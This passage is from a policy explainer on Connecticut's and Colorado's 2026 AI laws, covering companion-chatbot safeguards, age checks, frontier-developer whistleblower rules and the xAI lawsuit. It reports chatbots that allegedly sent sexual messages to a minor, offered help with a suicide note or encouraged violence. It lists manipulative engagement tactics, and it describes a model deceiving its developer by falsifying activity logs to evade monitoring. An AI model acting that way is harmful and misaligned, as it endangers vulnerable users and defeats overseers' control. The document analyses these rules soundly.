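- narrow teaching tools that follow a school curriculum;
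- health-care support tools that do not seem human or try to meet emotional needs;
- tools for a single topic or task, unless their main function is to discuss mental health; and
- companies that supply a model to others, to the extent that they do not "solely determine" how it reaches users.

Under the last exclusion, if a company licenses its language model to the maker of a companion app, the app maker is responsible for following the rules. A company such as Character.AI, whose users create the characters, might try to claim this exclusion too by arguing that its users help to determine each chatbot's "specific use case". A court would probably reject this argument, since it would exempt some of the services that worried legislators most.

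### Crisis protocols and reminders in Connecticut

Section 5 protects users of all ages. An operator, meaning a business or person that provides an AI companion, must have a protocol for users who are at risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent physical violence. It has three parts:

1. The companion must use evidence-based methods to detect statements "clearly indicating" such a risk, and the operator must take measures to stop it from encouraging the harm.
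2. When it detects a risk, it must refer the user to mental-health resources, including the 988 suicide-prevention line.
3. If the user expresses a risk again, it must refer them to mental-health services in a way that follows clinical best practice.

The operator must publish the protocol prominently on its website. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the companion from claiming to be human or contradicting a notice that it is not.

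The act also requires reminders, but only if the companion would lead a reasonable person to think they were talking to a human. The operator can either display a permanent written notice or give the reminder at the start of the first conversation in any 24-hour period and repeat it during continuous use, at least every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. The operator of an app with "AI" in its name and on every screen could argue that the app does not mislead anyone and so never has to send a reminder.

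### Connecticut's rules for minors

Section 6 applies if an operator knows, or has reason to believe, that a user is under 18. The operator must then take measures to prevent the companion from:

- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, disordered eating or unlawful use of alcohol or drugs;
- having romantic, erotic or sexually explicit interactions with the user;
- discouraging the user from seeking help from a mental-health professional or an appropriate adult; or
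- using manipulative techniques that are intended to prolong the interaction.

The act lists eight manipulative techniques. A companion may not prompt a minor to use it for emotional support, praise the minor excessively, or imitate a romantic relationship. It may not pretend to feel lonely or abandoned when the minor wants to leave. It may not try to isolate the minor from family and friends, encourage the minor to keep secrets from parents, discourage breaks, or ask for purchases as a condition of continuing the relationship.

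Each technique counts only if it is "intended to extend interaction", and intent may be hard to prove. Training a model on users' ratings, for example, may produce a chatbot that flatters people without anyone intending it. The attorney general could rely instead on a separate clause against optimising engagement in ways that disregard the other rules for minors.

An AI companion may offer mental-health services to minors only if it is designed for that purpose and its developers follow clinical best practice and make clear who is accountable for harm. It must state at the start of each interaction that it is not a licensed professional, and nobody may market it as a substitute for one. Information about its functions, limits and privacy policies must be available to the minor and to the professional treating them.

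The definition of a mental-health service includes "crisis intervention", so a general-purpose chatbot that spends the night talking with a distressed 15-year-old might be offering a service it is not allowed to offer. A cautious operator could make its chatbot give the 988 crisis line's number and little else, which would leave less help for a teenager who is willing to keep talking to the chatbot but not to call.

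Operators must also give minors and their parents tools to manage screen time and account settings.

The operator's measures must "meet or exceed industry standards". Companies therefore have some influence over their own obligations, because the standard may be low if most of the industry does little.

### What an operator must know about age

Connecticut does not require operators to check users' ages. An operator is also not liable under the state's main rules for minors if it had reason to believe, before providing the companion, that the user was an adult.

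Suppose a 15-year-old in Hartford signs up with a false birth date that makes her 21. A week later she mentions her ninth-grade biology test. The operator now has reason to believe she is a minor, but it could argue that the birth date protects it because it came first. The attorney general could reply that the operator provides the companion again each time she opens the app, so what it has learned since she signed up also counts. That reading would protect children better, but the law's text does not settle the question.

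### Whether families can sue in Connecticut

Violations of sections 5 and 6 are unfair or deceptive trade practices. Only the attorney general can enforce either section, and neither has a cure period. Unlike section 6, section 5 also states that it creates no private right of action and that section 42-110g of Connecticut's statutes does not apply. Section 42-110g lets people sue over unfair trade practices that cost them money or property.

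Leaving these sentences out of section 6 does not seem to let families sue over harm to minors, because section 6 still provides that the attorney general "solely" enforces it. A parent could argue that legislators left them out deliberately to allow such suits, but a private suit would leave "solely" with little meaning. Even if a court accepted the argument, the parent would have to show a financial loss, such as subscription fees.

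Families can still sue under other laws, such as those on defective products or negligence. Several families settled claims against Character.AI in January 2026, before either state's rules existed.

### Which chatbots Colorado covers

The Colorado General Assembly's summary of the enacted law, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), defines a conversational AI service as a public AI system that "primarily simulates human conversation". The service does not have to sustain a relationship, so a chatbot with no memory may be covered in Colorado but not in Connecticut. IAPP's *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* places Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska among the states with the broadest definitions.

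Colorado's exclusions include services limited to a "narrow and discrete topic", tools designed and marketed mainly for businesses, and game characters that discuss only the game. Two other exclusions depend on whether a service is designed to simulate emotional companionship or encourage emotional dependence. In August the Colorado Department of Law proposed factors for deciding this, such as whether users can give the chatbot a name and backstory, whether it recalls past conversations, and whether its developer failed to address flattery. Many popular assistants have some of these features.

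The Chatbot Safety Act did not require rules, but the Colorado Attorney General thought they would make companies' duties clearer, especially for annual reports. The department drafted the chatbot rules together with the rules for the ADMT Act and revised the draft in October, so the wording may have changed since August.

### Estimating users' ages in Colorado

Colorado requires chatbot operators to use commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods to estimate every user's age. The August draft would not let them rely only on a birth date the user types in. They would have to test their method's accuracy, use age signals from app stores and devices, and reconsider their estimate when new evidence appears. They could not treat someone as an adult based on an inconclusive result.

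The protections for minors apply when an operator knows that a user is under 18 or wilfully disregards clear and convincing evidence of it. The draft's examples of such evidence include complaints from parents and repeated talk about school. If the 15-year-old from Hartford lived in Denver, the operator could not rely on her false birth date once it had such evidence.

### Colorado's duties to minors and other users

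Operators must tell all users that they are talking to AI, even if no one could mistake the chatbot for a human. For adults, the August draft would require this at the start of the first conversation each day, whenever a user asks, and at least every three hours unless a notice stays on the screen. Switching to another character or chat would not restart the three hours. On-screen notices for minors would have to stay visible throughout the conversation, in type at least as large as any other text on the screen.

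Operators must also have a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm and must refer them to a crisis service. They may not present a chatbot's output as equivalent to the work of a licensed doctor, lawyer, mental-health professional or dietitian. Under the draft, the department would consider whether the company had tried to stop users from creating characters with names such as "therapist".

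The law sets two standards for protecting minors from harmful content. Operators must take "technically feasible measures" against sexually explicit content, but only "reasonable measures" against responses that simulate emotional dependence or isolate a minor from real-world support. The wording matters because a company might claim that no available filter works well enough. The August draft would make that claim harder to defend because the department would ask whether competitors already use such safeguards, whether the company tested alternatives, and whether it could have redesigned the service or not released it.

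For emotional dependence, the department would look for tests with realistic scenarios involving minors. These would check whether the chatbot claims to be in a romantic relationship with a child, asks the child to keep secrets, or uses guilt to prolong a conversation. Connecticut's list covers much the same behaviour, but Colorado's draft gives companies more detail on how to test for it.

Colorado also bans giving minors points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals to increase their use of a chatbot. The draft counts badges and login streaks as rewards, but a badge that always arrives on the seventh day is predictable, so it might still be legal.

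Minors and their parents must have tools to manage privacy and account settings. Under the draft, the service could not remember a minor's earlier conversations or train on the minor's data unless someone changed the default settings. Turning off memory could weaken a child's emotional attachment to a chatbot, but the chatbot might also forget that the child was suicidal the day before.

### Annual reports and penalties in Colorado

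Each operator must send the attorney general an annual report from 1 July 2027. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026) says the department must publish the reports on its website and can do so with its existing budget. Under the August draft, the first report is due by 1 July 2027, although it must cover all of that year.

Under the draft, operators would report the number of crisis referrals, the total number of conversations, and the share of referrals that went to users who were at risk. That share shows how many referrals were unnecessary, but not how many at-risk users the chatbot missed. If 1,000 users are at risk and a chatbot refers 600 people, 540 of whom are at risk, then 90% of its referrals are accurate even though it has missed 460 at-risk users. The draft requires operators to describe how they measure missed cases and to report the metrics they use, but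 it does not require a standard figure that the public could compare across companies.

The penalties are less clear. According to the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor, the version that passed the House made a violation a deceptive trade practice with a $5,000 penalty. Each output would have counted separately, so 200 sexual messages to one child could have cost a company $1 million. The official summary of the enacted law does not mention a penalty, so senators may have changed or removed this clause. The law is part of the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which normally allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

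### The two sets of rules compared

| Subject | Connecticut | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Those that can sustain a relationship across conversations | Public services that primarily simulate human conversation |
| Checking age | Not required, but operators must act on what they have reason to believe | Operators must estimate every user's age |
| Reminders for adults | Every three hours, if the chatbot could pass for human | Every three hours (August draft) |
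| Reminders for minors | Every hour, if the chatbot could pass for human | On-screen notice visible throughout (August draft) |
| Crisis protocol | Suicide, self-harm and imminent violence | Suicide and self-harm |
| Sexual content for minors | Measures that meet industry standards; also covers romance | Technically feasible measures |
| Emotional manipulation of minors | Eight listed techniques | Reasonable measures against dependence and isolation |
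| Mental-health services | Strict conditions for minors | No claim to be equivalent to a licensed professional, for any user |
| Tools for parents | Screen time and account settings | Privacy and account settings |
| Public information | Operator publishes its protocol | State publishes annual reports |

### Who lobbied on the chatbot rules

In Colorado, the companies were more comfortable with the bill than some bereaved parents. Cynthia Montoya of Thornton, whose 13-year-old daughter Juliana Peralta died by suicide in 2023 after using Character.AI, had asked legislators for a law to make chatbots safer. She then testified against the bill they wrote, according to the Colorado General Assembly (2026) record of the House hearing. Blue Rising, a group of parents whose children were harmed online, opposed it in both chambers.

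Representative Sean Camacho, one of the bill's sponsors, said the sponsors had worked with technology companies on rules the companies could reasonably implement (KUNC, *AI chatbots operating in Colorado would have to take steps*, 2026). In March, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found that Colorado's bill resembled five others and that most of them exempted chatbots inside a larger service, which could have benefited Google and Meta. Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, but that does not show that it helped write Colorado's. Camacho said the sponsors had borrowed from several states' laws.

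Opponents got one significant change. Senator Kyle Mullica, who represents Montoya's district, persuaded the Senate to require chatbots to end conversations that become sexually explicit, even if the chatbot raised the subject, the Miami Herald reports. The Senate then passed the bill 24 to 11, and the House accepted the changes 48 to 16.

Healthier Colorado, an advocacy group, celebrated the signing in *Colorado Now Has the Strongest Conversational AI Child Safety Law* (2026), but parents from Blue Rising still wanted legislators to strengthen the law in 2027. Wilson (2026) reports in *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* that they worry phrases such as "technically feasible" leave too much to the technology companies. They made their case in October alongside Attorney General Weiser, who had already drafted rules meant to make those phrases more demanding.

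In Connecticut, technology trade groups openly opposed SB 5, including its chatbot rules. Connecticut Voices for Children criticised the phrase "reasonably foreseeable", which does not appear in the enacted chatbot sections. Those sections do refer to "industry standards", which could give companies similar leeway.

### Whether the safeguards would prevent known failures

Lawsuits and press reports describe particular chatbot failures, so readers can check whether the new rules would apply to them. These sources cannot show how often chatbots fail, and companies dispute some of the claims.

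Juliana's case fits the rules best. NPR reports that Character.AI's chatbots sent her sexual messages even after she asked them to stop. Her mother says another chatbot did nothing when Juliana shared suicidal thoughts. Both states now require safeguards against sexual messages and a referral for suicidal users. The referral applies to users of any age, but the rules on sexual content depend on the user's age. Colorado's duty to estimate ages would therefore make those rules more likely to protect a 13-year-old who lied about her age.

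Before Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died, ChatGPT offered to help write his suicide note, according to NPR. Connecticut bans output that "encourages" suicide, and a company might claim that helping with a note is not encouragement. Colorado's draft covers this case more clearly because it describes a broader duty to prevent responses that facilitate suicide.

The case of Jonathan Gavalas suggests that a referral may not be enough. He was 36, so the rules for minors would not have protected him. His family's lawsuit alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot encouraged him to commit mass violence before he died by suicide. Google said Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline. Connecticut would require a second referral if he expressed a risk again, but it would not require the chatbot to end the conversation or alert a person. Connecticut's ban on encouraging violence is more relevant,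 and Colorado's crisis protocol has no equivalent.

Neither state's rules deal well with delusions like those in the Greenwich killings, which supporters of Connecticut's law cited. Connecticut's ban on excessive praise applies only to minors. Its crisis protocol begins only when a user clearly indicates a risk, so a man who says his mother is spying on him may not trigger it.

A protocol can also miss a suicidal user who speaks indirectly, for example by asking who would look after his dog. Colorado's draft addresses this better by requiring operators to explain how they handle ambiguous signs and risks that build up over many conversations. Operators could still use poor methods until the attorney general objected.

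### Free speech and age checks

NetChoice told Connecticut's legislators that age checks raise free-speech concerns, and companies could also challenge the limits on what chatbots may say to teenagers. Colorado's legislators tried to answer such objections with a clause saying that the law does not authorise content moderation inconsistent with the US Constitution. The clause may encourage judges to read the law narrowly, but a rule that violates the First Amendment would still be invalid.

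The rules on sexual content are probably the easiest to defend in court. In 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. But in 2011 it struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, so a state cannot restrict speech to children merely because it seems harmful. Connecticut's rule against excessive praise may be harder to defend. The state could argue that the rule regulates a technique for keeping children on an app, not an opinion. That argument is stronger because the rule applies only to praise intended to extend the interaction.

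The privacy objection is more practical. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress told Transformer that there is "no way to verify a user is a minor without being privacy invasive". He was discussing Hawaii's bill, but his point applies more strongly to Colorado, which requires an age estimate for everyone. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, an AI advocacy group, countered that protecting only users whom a company already knows to be minors is a "technical loophole". Connecticut's rules avoid universal age checks but are closer to that loophole.

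Colorado's August draft includes privacy protections for age checks. Operators could not make government ID the only option or reuse the data for other purposes, and should delete it as soon as possible. They could accept a cryptographic proof that shows them only that a user is over 18. Someone would still have to verify the user's age before issuing the proof, but the chatbot company would not need to see the documents.

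The draft undermines this protection by also requiring operators to keep checking conversations, behaviour and payment methods for signs of age. It does not exempt adults who have already proved their age, even though users may discuss their health or marriages with a chatbot.

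## Frontier developers, AI subscriptions and synthetic content

Connecticut's CART Act also regulates the companies that train the most powerful AI models, including models that run some chatbots. Its rules for these developers protect employees who report dangers but do not require the companies to test their models or publish safety plans. Colorado's ADMT Act has no equivalent rules. Other parts of the CART Act cover AI-generated images, the state's own use of AI and minors' use of social media. Legislators in both states also passed separate AI bills in 2026 on subjects such as personalised prices and psychotherapy.

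### Which developers and dangers Connecticut covers

Section 2 took effect on 1 October 2026. The Connecticut General Assembly defines a frontier developer as anyone doing business in the state who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or intends to. Performing that many operations would take 10,000 chips almost four months if each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training, so a company that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning is over the threshold.

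A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the last calendar year. A laboratory with no revenue can qualify if a large company controls it.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must either:

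- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or
- act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

If a hacker directs a model step by step to shut down a hospital network, the attack might fall outside the definition because a human is supervising the model. The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

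### Which employees the act protects

A frontier developer may not have a rule, policy or contract that lets it punish any employee for conduct that Connecticut's general whistleblower statute already protects, such as reporting a suspected violation of the law to a public body.

A further protection applies only to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing at least one of these risks:

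- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or theft or alteration of them, that causes death, injury or property damage;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury; and
- a model's use of deception against its own developer.

The deception must undermine the developer's control or monitoring, show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. For example, falsifying activity logs during ordinary work might qualify.

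Covered employees are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe that an issue they report indicates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. This leaves two gaps. A researcher who works on loss of control is covered, but this protection does not apply if she reports a fault that could kill ten people, because that danger is too small to count as catastrophic. An engineer who works on billing software is not covered, even if he finds falsified logs that may reveal a catastrophic risk. He could go to a state agency under the general statute, but that mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and training a dangerous model may not break any law.

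Section 2 bans rules, policies and contracts that permit retaliation. This is narrower than the ban on retaliation that Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* describes. A developer that dismissed a researcher in breach of its own written policy could argue that it had not violated the section. The attorney general could reply that the dismissal enforced an unwritten policy.

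### The anonymous reporting channel

By 1 January 2027, each large frontier developer must have a reasonable internal process for covered employees to report catastrophic dangers anonymously. The developer must give the employee reasonable updates on its investigation and any action it takes. It could do this without learning who the employee is by using a website where each report has a case number and password.

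The company must share reports and updates with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but not with any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in the report. Directors could then find it hard to claim that they didn't know about a danger. A quarter is a long time to wait if the danger is urgent, but the company can share a report sooner.

Section 2 contains no duty to take immediate action to eliminate dangers, although Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* lists one. The company also does not have to tell the state about a report.

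All frontier developers, large or not, must tell covered employees about their rights. They can display a notice at work, give a copy to new staff and periodically send one to remote staff. Alternatively, they can send every covered employee a written notice each year and obtain an acknowledgement.

### Whether a $1,000 penalty matters

The maximum civil penalty is $1,000 per violation, which a developer with $500 million in annual revenue earns in about a minute. The act does not specify how to count violations. If a company failed to notify 200 covered employees and each omission counted separately, the maximum would be $200,000, which is still small for a company of that size. For most of the CART Act's other rules, the maximum is $5,000 per wilful violation, so the lowest maximum applies to some of the richest companies.

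The attorney general's other powers matter more. He can ask a court to order a developer to set up a reporting channel or withdraw an unlawful policy, and the order stays in force while the company appeals. He might also ask the court to reinstate a dismissed researcher. A company that disobeyed an order would be in contempt, and a judge could then impose much larger fines. If the state wins, it can recover its investigation costs, expert witness fees and reasonable legal fees. In a contested case, these could easily exceed the penalty.

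These powers should be enough to make a company add a missing channel or fix a bad policy once the state knows about it. They are less likely to deter a company from quietly pushing out one researcher, because the attorney general may never hear about it. Section 2 does not expressly let the researcher sue, although she might have a claim under the general whistleblower statute.

### California's SB 53

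Connecticut's legislators took most of these definitions from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026. Mondaq notes that California's law combines whistleblower protections with broader obligations. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

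California's whistleblower rules are also somewhat stronger. They let employees sue over violations and require monthly updates for those who report anonymously. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, which Connecticut's definition omits.

A developer that already complies with SB 53 will probably need to change little for Connecticut. The main practical difference is that a second attorney general can take it to court.

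### What AI subscribers must be told

Section 1 of the CART Act set rules for AI subscriptions, but legislators repealed it before it took effect. They replaced it with section 46 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), a long consumer-protection law that also covers cannabis and fire inspections. LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026) shows that Governor Lamont signed this law on 2 June, six days after he approved the CART Act. The new subscription rules took effect on 1 October, the date set for the old ones.

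The replacement imposes similar duties to the original but on fewer companies, although the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) calls the two versions "substantially similar". The original covered any business that sold an AI product by subscription. The replacement covers only companies that make systems for generating images, audio or video, have more than a million monthly users and sell subscriptions to the public. Text-only chatbots are probably exempt, although the definition mentions systems that use "natural language processing".

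Before it takes a customer's money, the provider must give written notice of the key terms, and the customer must accept them in writing. The notice must disclose:

- any limits on use, such as the number of images a customer can generate;
- any limits the provider may impose because of the customer's conduct; and
- whether the provider can choose to restrict access or reduce the quantity or quality of any function.

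Suppose a video generator charges $20 a month for 50 videos and switches customers to a cheaper model when demand is high. The provider must disclose the 50-video limit and that it may reduce quality, but it can still make the switch. It could meet the second requirement by stating that it may reduce any feature at any time, and customers would learn little from that about the service they will get.

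When a subscription renews, the notice only has to cover new or changed limits and powers. The rules on acceptance are less clear. Read literally, they require a customer with a monthly plan to accept the terms in writing 12 times a year. A provider could argue that the first acceptance is enough if nothing has changed.

Only the attorney general can enforce these rules. Wiggin and Dana's *2026 Legislative Session CUTPA Developments Advisory* (2026) describes this restriction as the year's most significant development under Connecticut's unfair trade practices law, which has traditionally allowed private lawsuits.

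### Marking AI-generated content

Since 1 October 2026, section 15 of the CART Act has required companies to mark the images, audio and video that their AI systems create or materially alter. The requirement applies to the makers of publicly available systems with more than a million monthly users. AI-generated text does not need a mark, and neither does a photograph that someone has only cropped, resized or brightened with AI. The section also exempts business-to-business uses, video games, and systems used solely for upscaling, noise reduction or compression.

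The mark is provenance data, which is information in the file about its origin and any changes. It must let a consumer assess whether the system made or altered the content, but it need not be visible on the image. Companies must also use reasonable methods to make the data hard to remove or tamper with. The act names one such method, the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. Under this standard, the software attaches a cryptographically signed record of how it made the file. If someone later edits the image or the record, the signature no longer matches.

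Both duties apply only as far as is commercially and technically reasonable. The mark can show that a picture came from an AI system, but companies do not have to include information that identifies a user.

The signature can reveal tampering, but a screenshot produces a new file without the record. Section 15 does not require social media platforms to keep the data or show it to users. Someone who wants to deceive people can use a smaller AI system that the section does not cover. A missing mark therefore does not prove that a picture is real, and the rule should help most when an honest publisher wants to check a file's origin.

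Legislators seem to have recognised part of this problem. By 1 February 2027, a working group must propose legislation requiring platforms to signal when they display synthetic content. Its other tasks include proposing rules for general-purpose models and plans for a specialised technology court.

### The regulatory sandbox and independent checks

Section 3 of Connecticut's law requires the state's economic development commissioner to start planning a regulatory sandbox in July 2027 and to recommend any necessary legislation by 1 January 2028. The sandbox would let companies test new AI products for a limited time under lighter rules. The commissioner must also ask other states with sandboxes about a shared programme, which could let a company test a product in several states at once.

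Legislators also replaced the CART Act's pilot programme for independent checks on AI models. The new version starts on 1 October 2027, three months later than the original, and ends on 31 March 2031. The Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five organisations to check whether models follow good practice for preventing harm. Each applicant must propose what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it.

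Developers that pass a check can use it as evidence if someone sues them over an injury or property damage of the kind the check covered. This evidence does not guarantee that they will win, and they cannot use it against the attorney general. They also cannot use it if they acted recklessly or misled the organisation.

The original version required the department to set minimum auditing standards in an agreement with each organisation, but in the replacement the organisations set their own. This could make the checks less reliable, since an organisation that depends on developers for business has a reason to be lenient. The department can still reject an application or revoke its approval.

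### State agencies, training and social media

State agencies must follow state policies on AI when they use it to deliver public assistance or in other ways that materially affect people's rights, safety or welfare. By the end of each year, starting in 2026, the Department of Administrative Services must publish a list of the AI systems that agencies use. The list must include each system's known risks, whether it can access personal information, and the date of its last impact assessment. By 2028, state officials must identify and publish government data that could be useful for AI.

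The act's main training measure is the Connecticut AI Academy, a set of online courses that the state must establish at Charter Oak State College by 31 December 2026. The courses are for workers, small businesses, teachers and people aged 13 to 20, among others. From January 2027 the labour department must tell everyone who claims unemployment benefits about the academy. The act also adds AI to the computer science that public schools must teach.

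From 1 January 2028, social media platforms may not show minors feeds based on their personal information or past activity unless a parent agrees. Platforms must use reasonable methods to determine users' ages, but can treat someone as an adult if the result is unclear. By default, minors will get at most an hour of personalised feeds a day, receive no notifications about those feeds between 9 pm and 8 am, and be able to get messages only from their connections. Each day, a health warning must fill at least three-quarters of a minor's screen for 30 seconds. A smaller version must appear after three hours of use and every hour after that.

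### Personalised prices and facial recognition in Connecticut

Connecticut also restricted "surveillance pricing", in which a business uses someone's personal data to set a price for that person. Governor Lamont signed the final version, House Bill 5563, on 4 June. *Connecticut bans retailers from using personal data to set prices* (Dinzeo, 2026) describes it as a ban for retailers and third-party delivery services. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Third Time's the Charm*, published before the signing, any other business that raises a price this way and advertises it online must add the words "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". A supermarket could not charge a shopper more because data suggests she is wealthy, but a hotel could if it displayed the warning.

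Businesses can still offer discounts, including loyalty schemes and offers to win back former customers, if they publish the terms. Prices can also vary with delivery costs or demand. Insurers are exempt, as are lenders that rely on credit reports or other factors that federal law lets them consider. The exception for discounts could weaken the law, because a shop might raise its standard price and then use personal data to decide who gets a discount.

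Sources disagree about when the pricing rules begin. The Future of Privacy Forum gives 1 February 2027, but Consumer Reports' *Statement on the signing of Connecticut’s surveillance pricing bill into law* gives 1 July 2027. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws* (2026) lists them among rights that started on 1 October 2026. The October date is the least likely because the notice cites Senate Bill 4, an earlier law whose pricing section legislators had already repealed. A retailer that complies by 1 February 2027 will be on time whether the rules begin in February or July.

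Public Act 26-100 also limits facial recognition. Since 1 October 2026, a business that uses it on its premises to prevent theft, fraud or other crimes may compare faces only with a database that it alone maintains. A shop therefore cannot check its customers against a list of suspected shoplifters shared by several chains. The business must also post signs at public entrances with a link to its policy. The restrictions do not apply to customers who consent to facial recognition as part of a purchase.

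Two other Connecticut laws deal with data that AI systems often use. Senate Bill 4 requires data brokers to register with the state by January 2027. By July 2028 the state must set up a system that lets residents ask all registered brokers to delete their data with a single request, and brokers must start complying in October 2028. Public Act 26-14 restricts how police and other public agencies use number-plate readers, including how long they can keep the data and when they can share it, according to UConn's *2026 Legislative Session Summary* (2026).

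### AI in health care and age checks in Colorado

Besides the ADMT Act and the chatbot law, Colorado's legislators passed two bills on AI in health care. Vivek (2026) explains in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* that House Bill 26-1139 sets requirements for health insurers that use AI in utilisation review, in which they decide whether a treatment is necessary enough to pay for. These requirements matter because the ADMT Act exempts most health plans. The bill also bars public and private insurers from covering psychotherapy conducted by AI, and bars mental-health providers from billing for services that an AI system provides.

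House Bill 26-1195 regulates how therapists use AI. According to Route Fifty's *These tech regulation laws passed the Colorado Legislature this year* (2026), therapists may not let a chatbot communicate directly with patients, or use AI to write a treatment plan without human review. They need a patient's consent before using AI to transcribe a session, but can use it for administrative work. If a person confides in a general-purpose chatbot at home, only the state's chatbot rules would apply, because no therapist is involved.

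Senate Bill 26-051 could make those chatbot rules easier to follow. Vivek reports that it requires operating system companies to ask for a user's age or birth date when someone sets up a device. The system then produces an age range, which apps must request when a user downloads and opens them. A chatbot app could use this range to decide whether to apply its protections for minors, unless it had reliable evidence that the range was wrong. The range would be wrong if someone entered a false age, and a child who borrowed a parent's phone would look like an adult.

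## The xAI lawsuit and federal attempts to override state AI laws

On 9 April 2026 xAI, the company that makes the Grok chatbot, sued Attorney General Phil Weiser in federal court in Colorado to block the 2024 Act. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. On 27 April the court halted enforcement of the Act and of any law that replaced it that legislative session, but by mid-November it had not ruled on any of xAI's claims.

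### xAI's six claims

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) makes six claims under the US Constitution. Weiser's reply was due on 12 June, but the court suspended that deadline, and his office told The Colorado Sun (2026) that it had "no comment". The state has therefore not answered the claims in court, although some of its likely answers are fairly obvious.

The first claim is about free speech. xAI argues that designing and training Grok is a form of expression, like designing a video game or a social media feed. It says the Act's duty of reasonable care would force it to change Grok's training data, fine-tuning or instructions. Grok would then promote Colorado's views on fairness instead of seeking the truth, the company says, and users would lose access to its unaltered answers. xAI also accuses the state of favouring one viewpoint, because the Act exempted systems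 used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. If the court agreed, Colorado would have to show that the Act was the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim. xAI says existing discrimination laws are a less restrictive option.

Colorado could reply that it was regulating decisions about jobs and loans, not conversation. The Supreme Court said in 2006 that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring regulates conduct, even though it forces an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only". This argument is strong for software that only scores résumés but weaker for Grok, because retraining the model to produce fairer scores might also change its answers to political questions.

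The second claim concerns the disclosures that developers owed to deployers, the public and the attorney general. Courts are lenient about some required commercial disclosures if they are "purely factual" and "uncontroversial". xAI argues that statements about algorithmic discrimination are neither, since researchers have proposed dozens of ways to measure bias and disagree about which to use. It adds that Colorado could test the models itself and publish the results. But the state's tests would not reveal how xAI had chosen its training data or what problems the company already knew about.

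Two claims are about interstate commerce. In the first, xAI argues that Colorado was regulating business in other states. For example, xAI, which has no offices in Colorado, could be liable under Colorado law if a Colorado resident visited a clinic in another state that used Grok to make a medical decision. The state could answer that the Act applied only to developers doing business in Colorado. It could also cite a 2023 Supreme Court decision upholding California's rules on pork, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. xAI relies on a footnote in that decision about laws that directly regulate transactions outside the state.

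The other commerce claim is that the Act's burdens clearly outweighed its local benefits. xAI points out that legislators made no findings that AI systems discriminate, and says existing laws already prohibit "discriminatory outcomes" in the same areas. The second argument is in tension with xAI's free-speech objection that the Act went beyond intentional discrimination. If other laws already prohibit those outcomes, the Act's definition of discrimination was less novel than xAI suggests.

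xAI's fifth claim is that the law is too vague. xAI asks how far back "historical discrimination" goes, and whether it includes the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the 19th century. Colorado could reply that courts have applied "reasonable care" for generations and that the attorney general could clarify other terms by rule. xAI considers that power part of the problem, because the same official would decide what the law meant and whom to sue.

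Finally, xAI argues that the diversity exemption violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. It says a developer could avoid liability by building racial preferences into its model, and that legislators had identified no specific past discrimination that would justify this. Colorado's best answer is that the exemption covered only systems used to widen a pool of applicants or customers, which is different from choosing among them by race.

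### The Justice Department's argument

The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April. The state did not object, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted the request the same day. National Law Review calls this the department's first intervention against a state AI law. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* attributes the intervention to the AI Litigation Task Force that President Trump's December 2025 order created.

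The department relied on equal protection, objecting both to the diversity exemption and to the duty to prevent unintentional disparities (Justice Department, 2026). Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon said the state was making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". In its complaint, quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the department argued that deployers had to monitor results, assess the risk of unlawful differences between groups and correct them. Because some differences are inevitable, it argued, companies worried about liability would adjust their systems by race or sex until the differences disappeared.

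The argument has some support in a 2009 Supreme Court ruling against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a firefighters' exam because white candidates had done better than others. But federal law has made employers liable for some unintentional disparities since 1971, and a broad win for the department could threaten that liability as well as Colorado's Act.

A company can also reduce a disparity without considering anyone's race or sex. If résumé software misreads career gaps and so excludes more women than men, the vendor can fix the error for everyone.

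### What halted enforcement in April

News reports gave different accounts of the pause. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* describes an order from a magistrate judge. *Colo. AG Agrees To Pause Enforcement Of Landmark AI Law* (Konnath, 2026) says Weiser agreed not to enforce the Act. StateScoop reports that he had indicated he would not enforce it and had asked the court for a delay.

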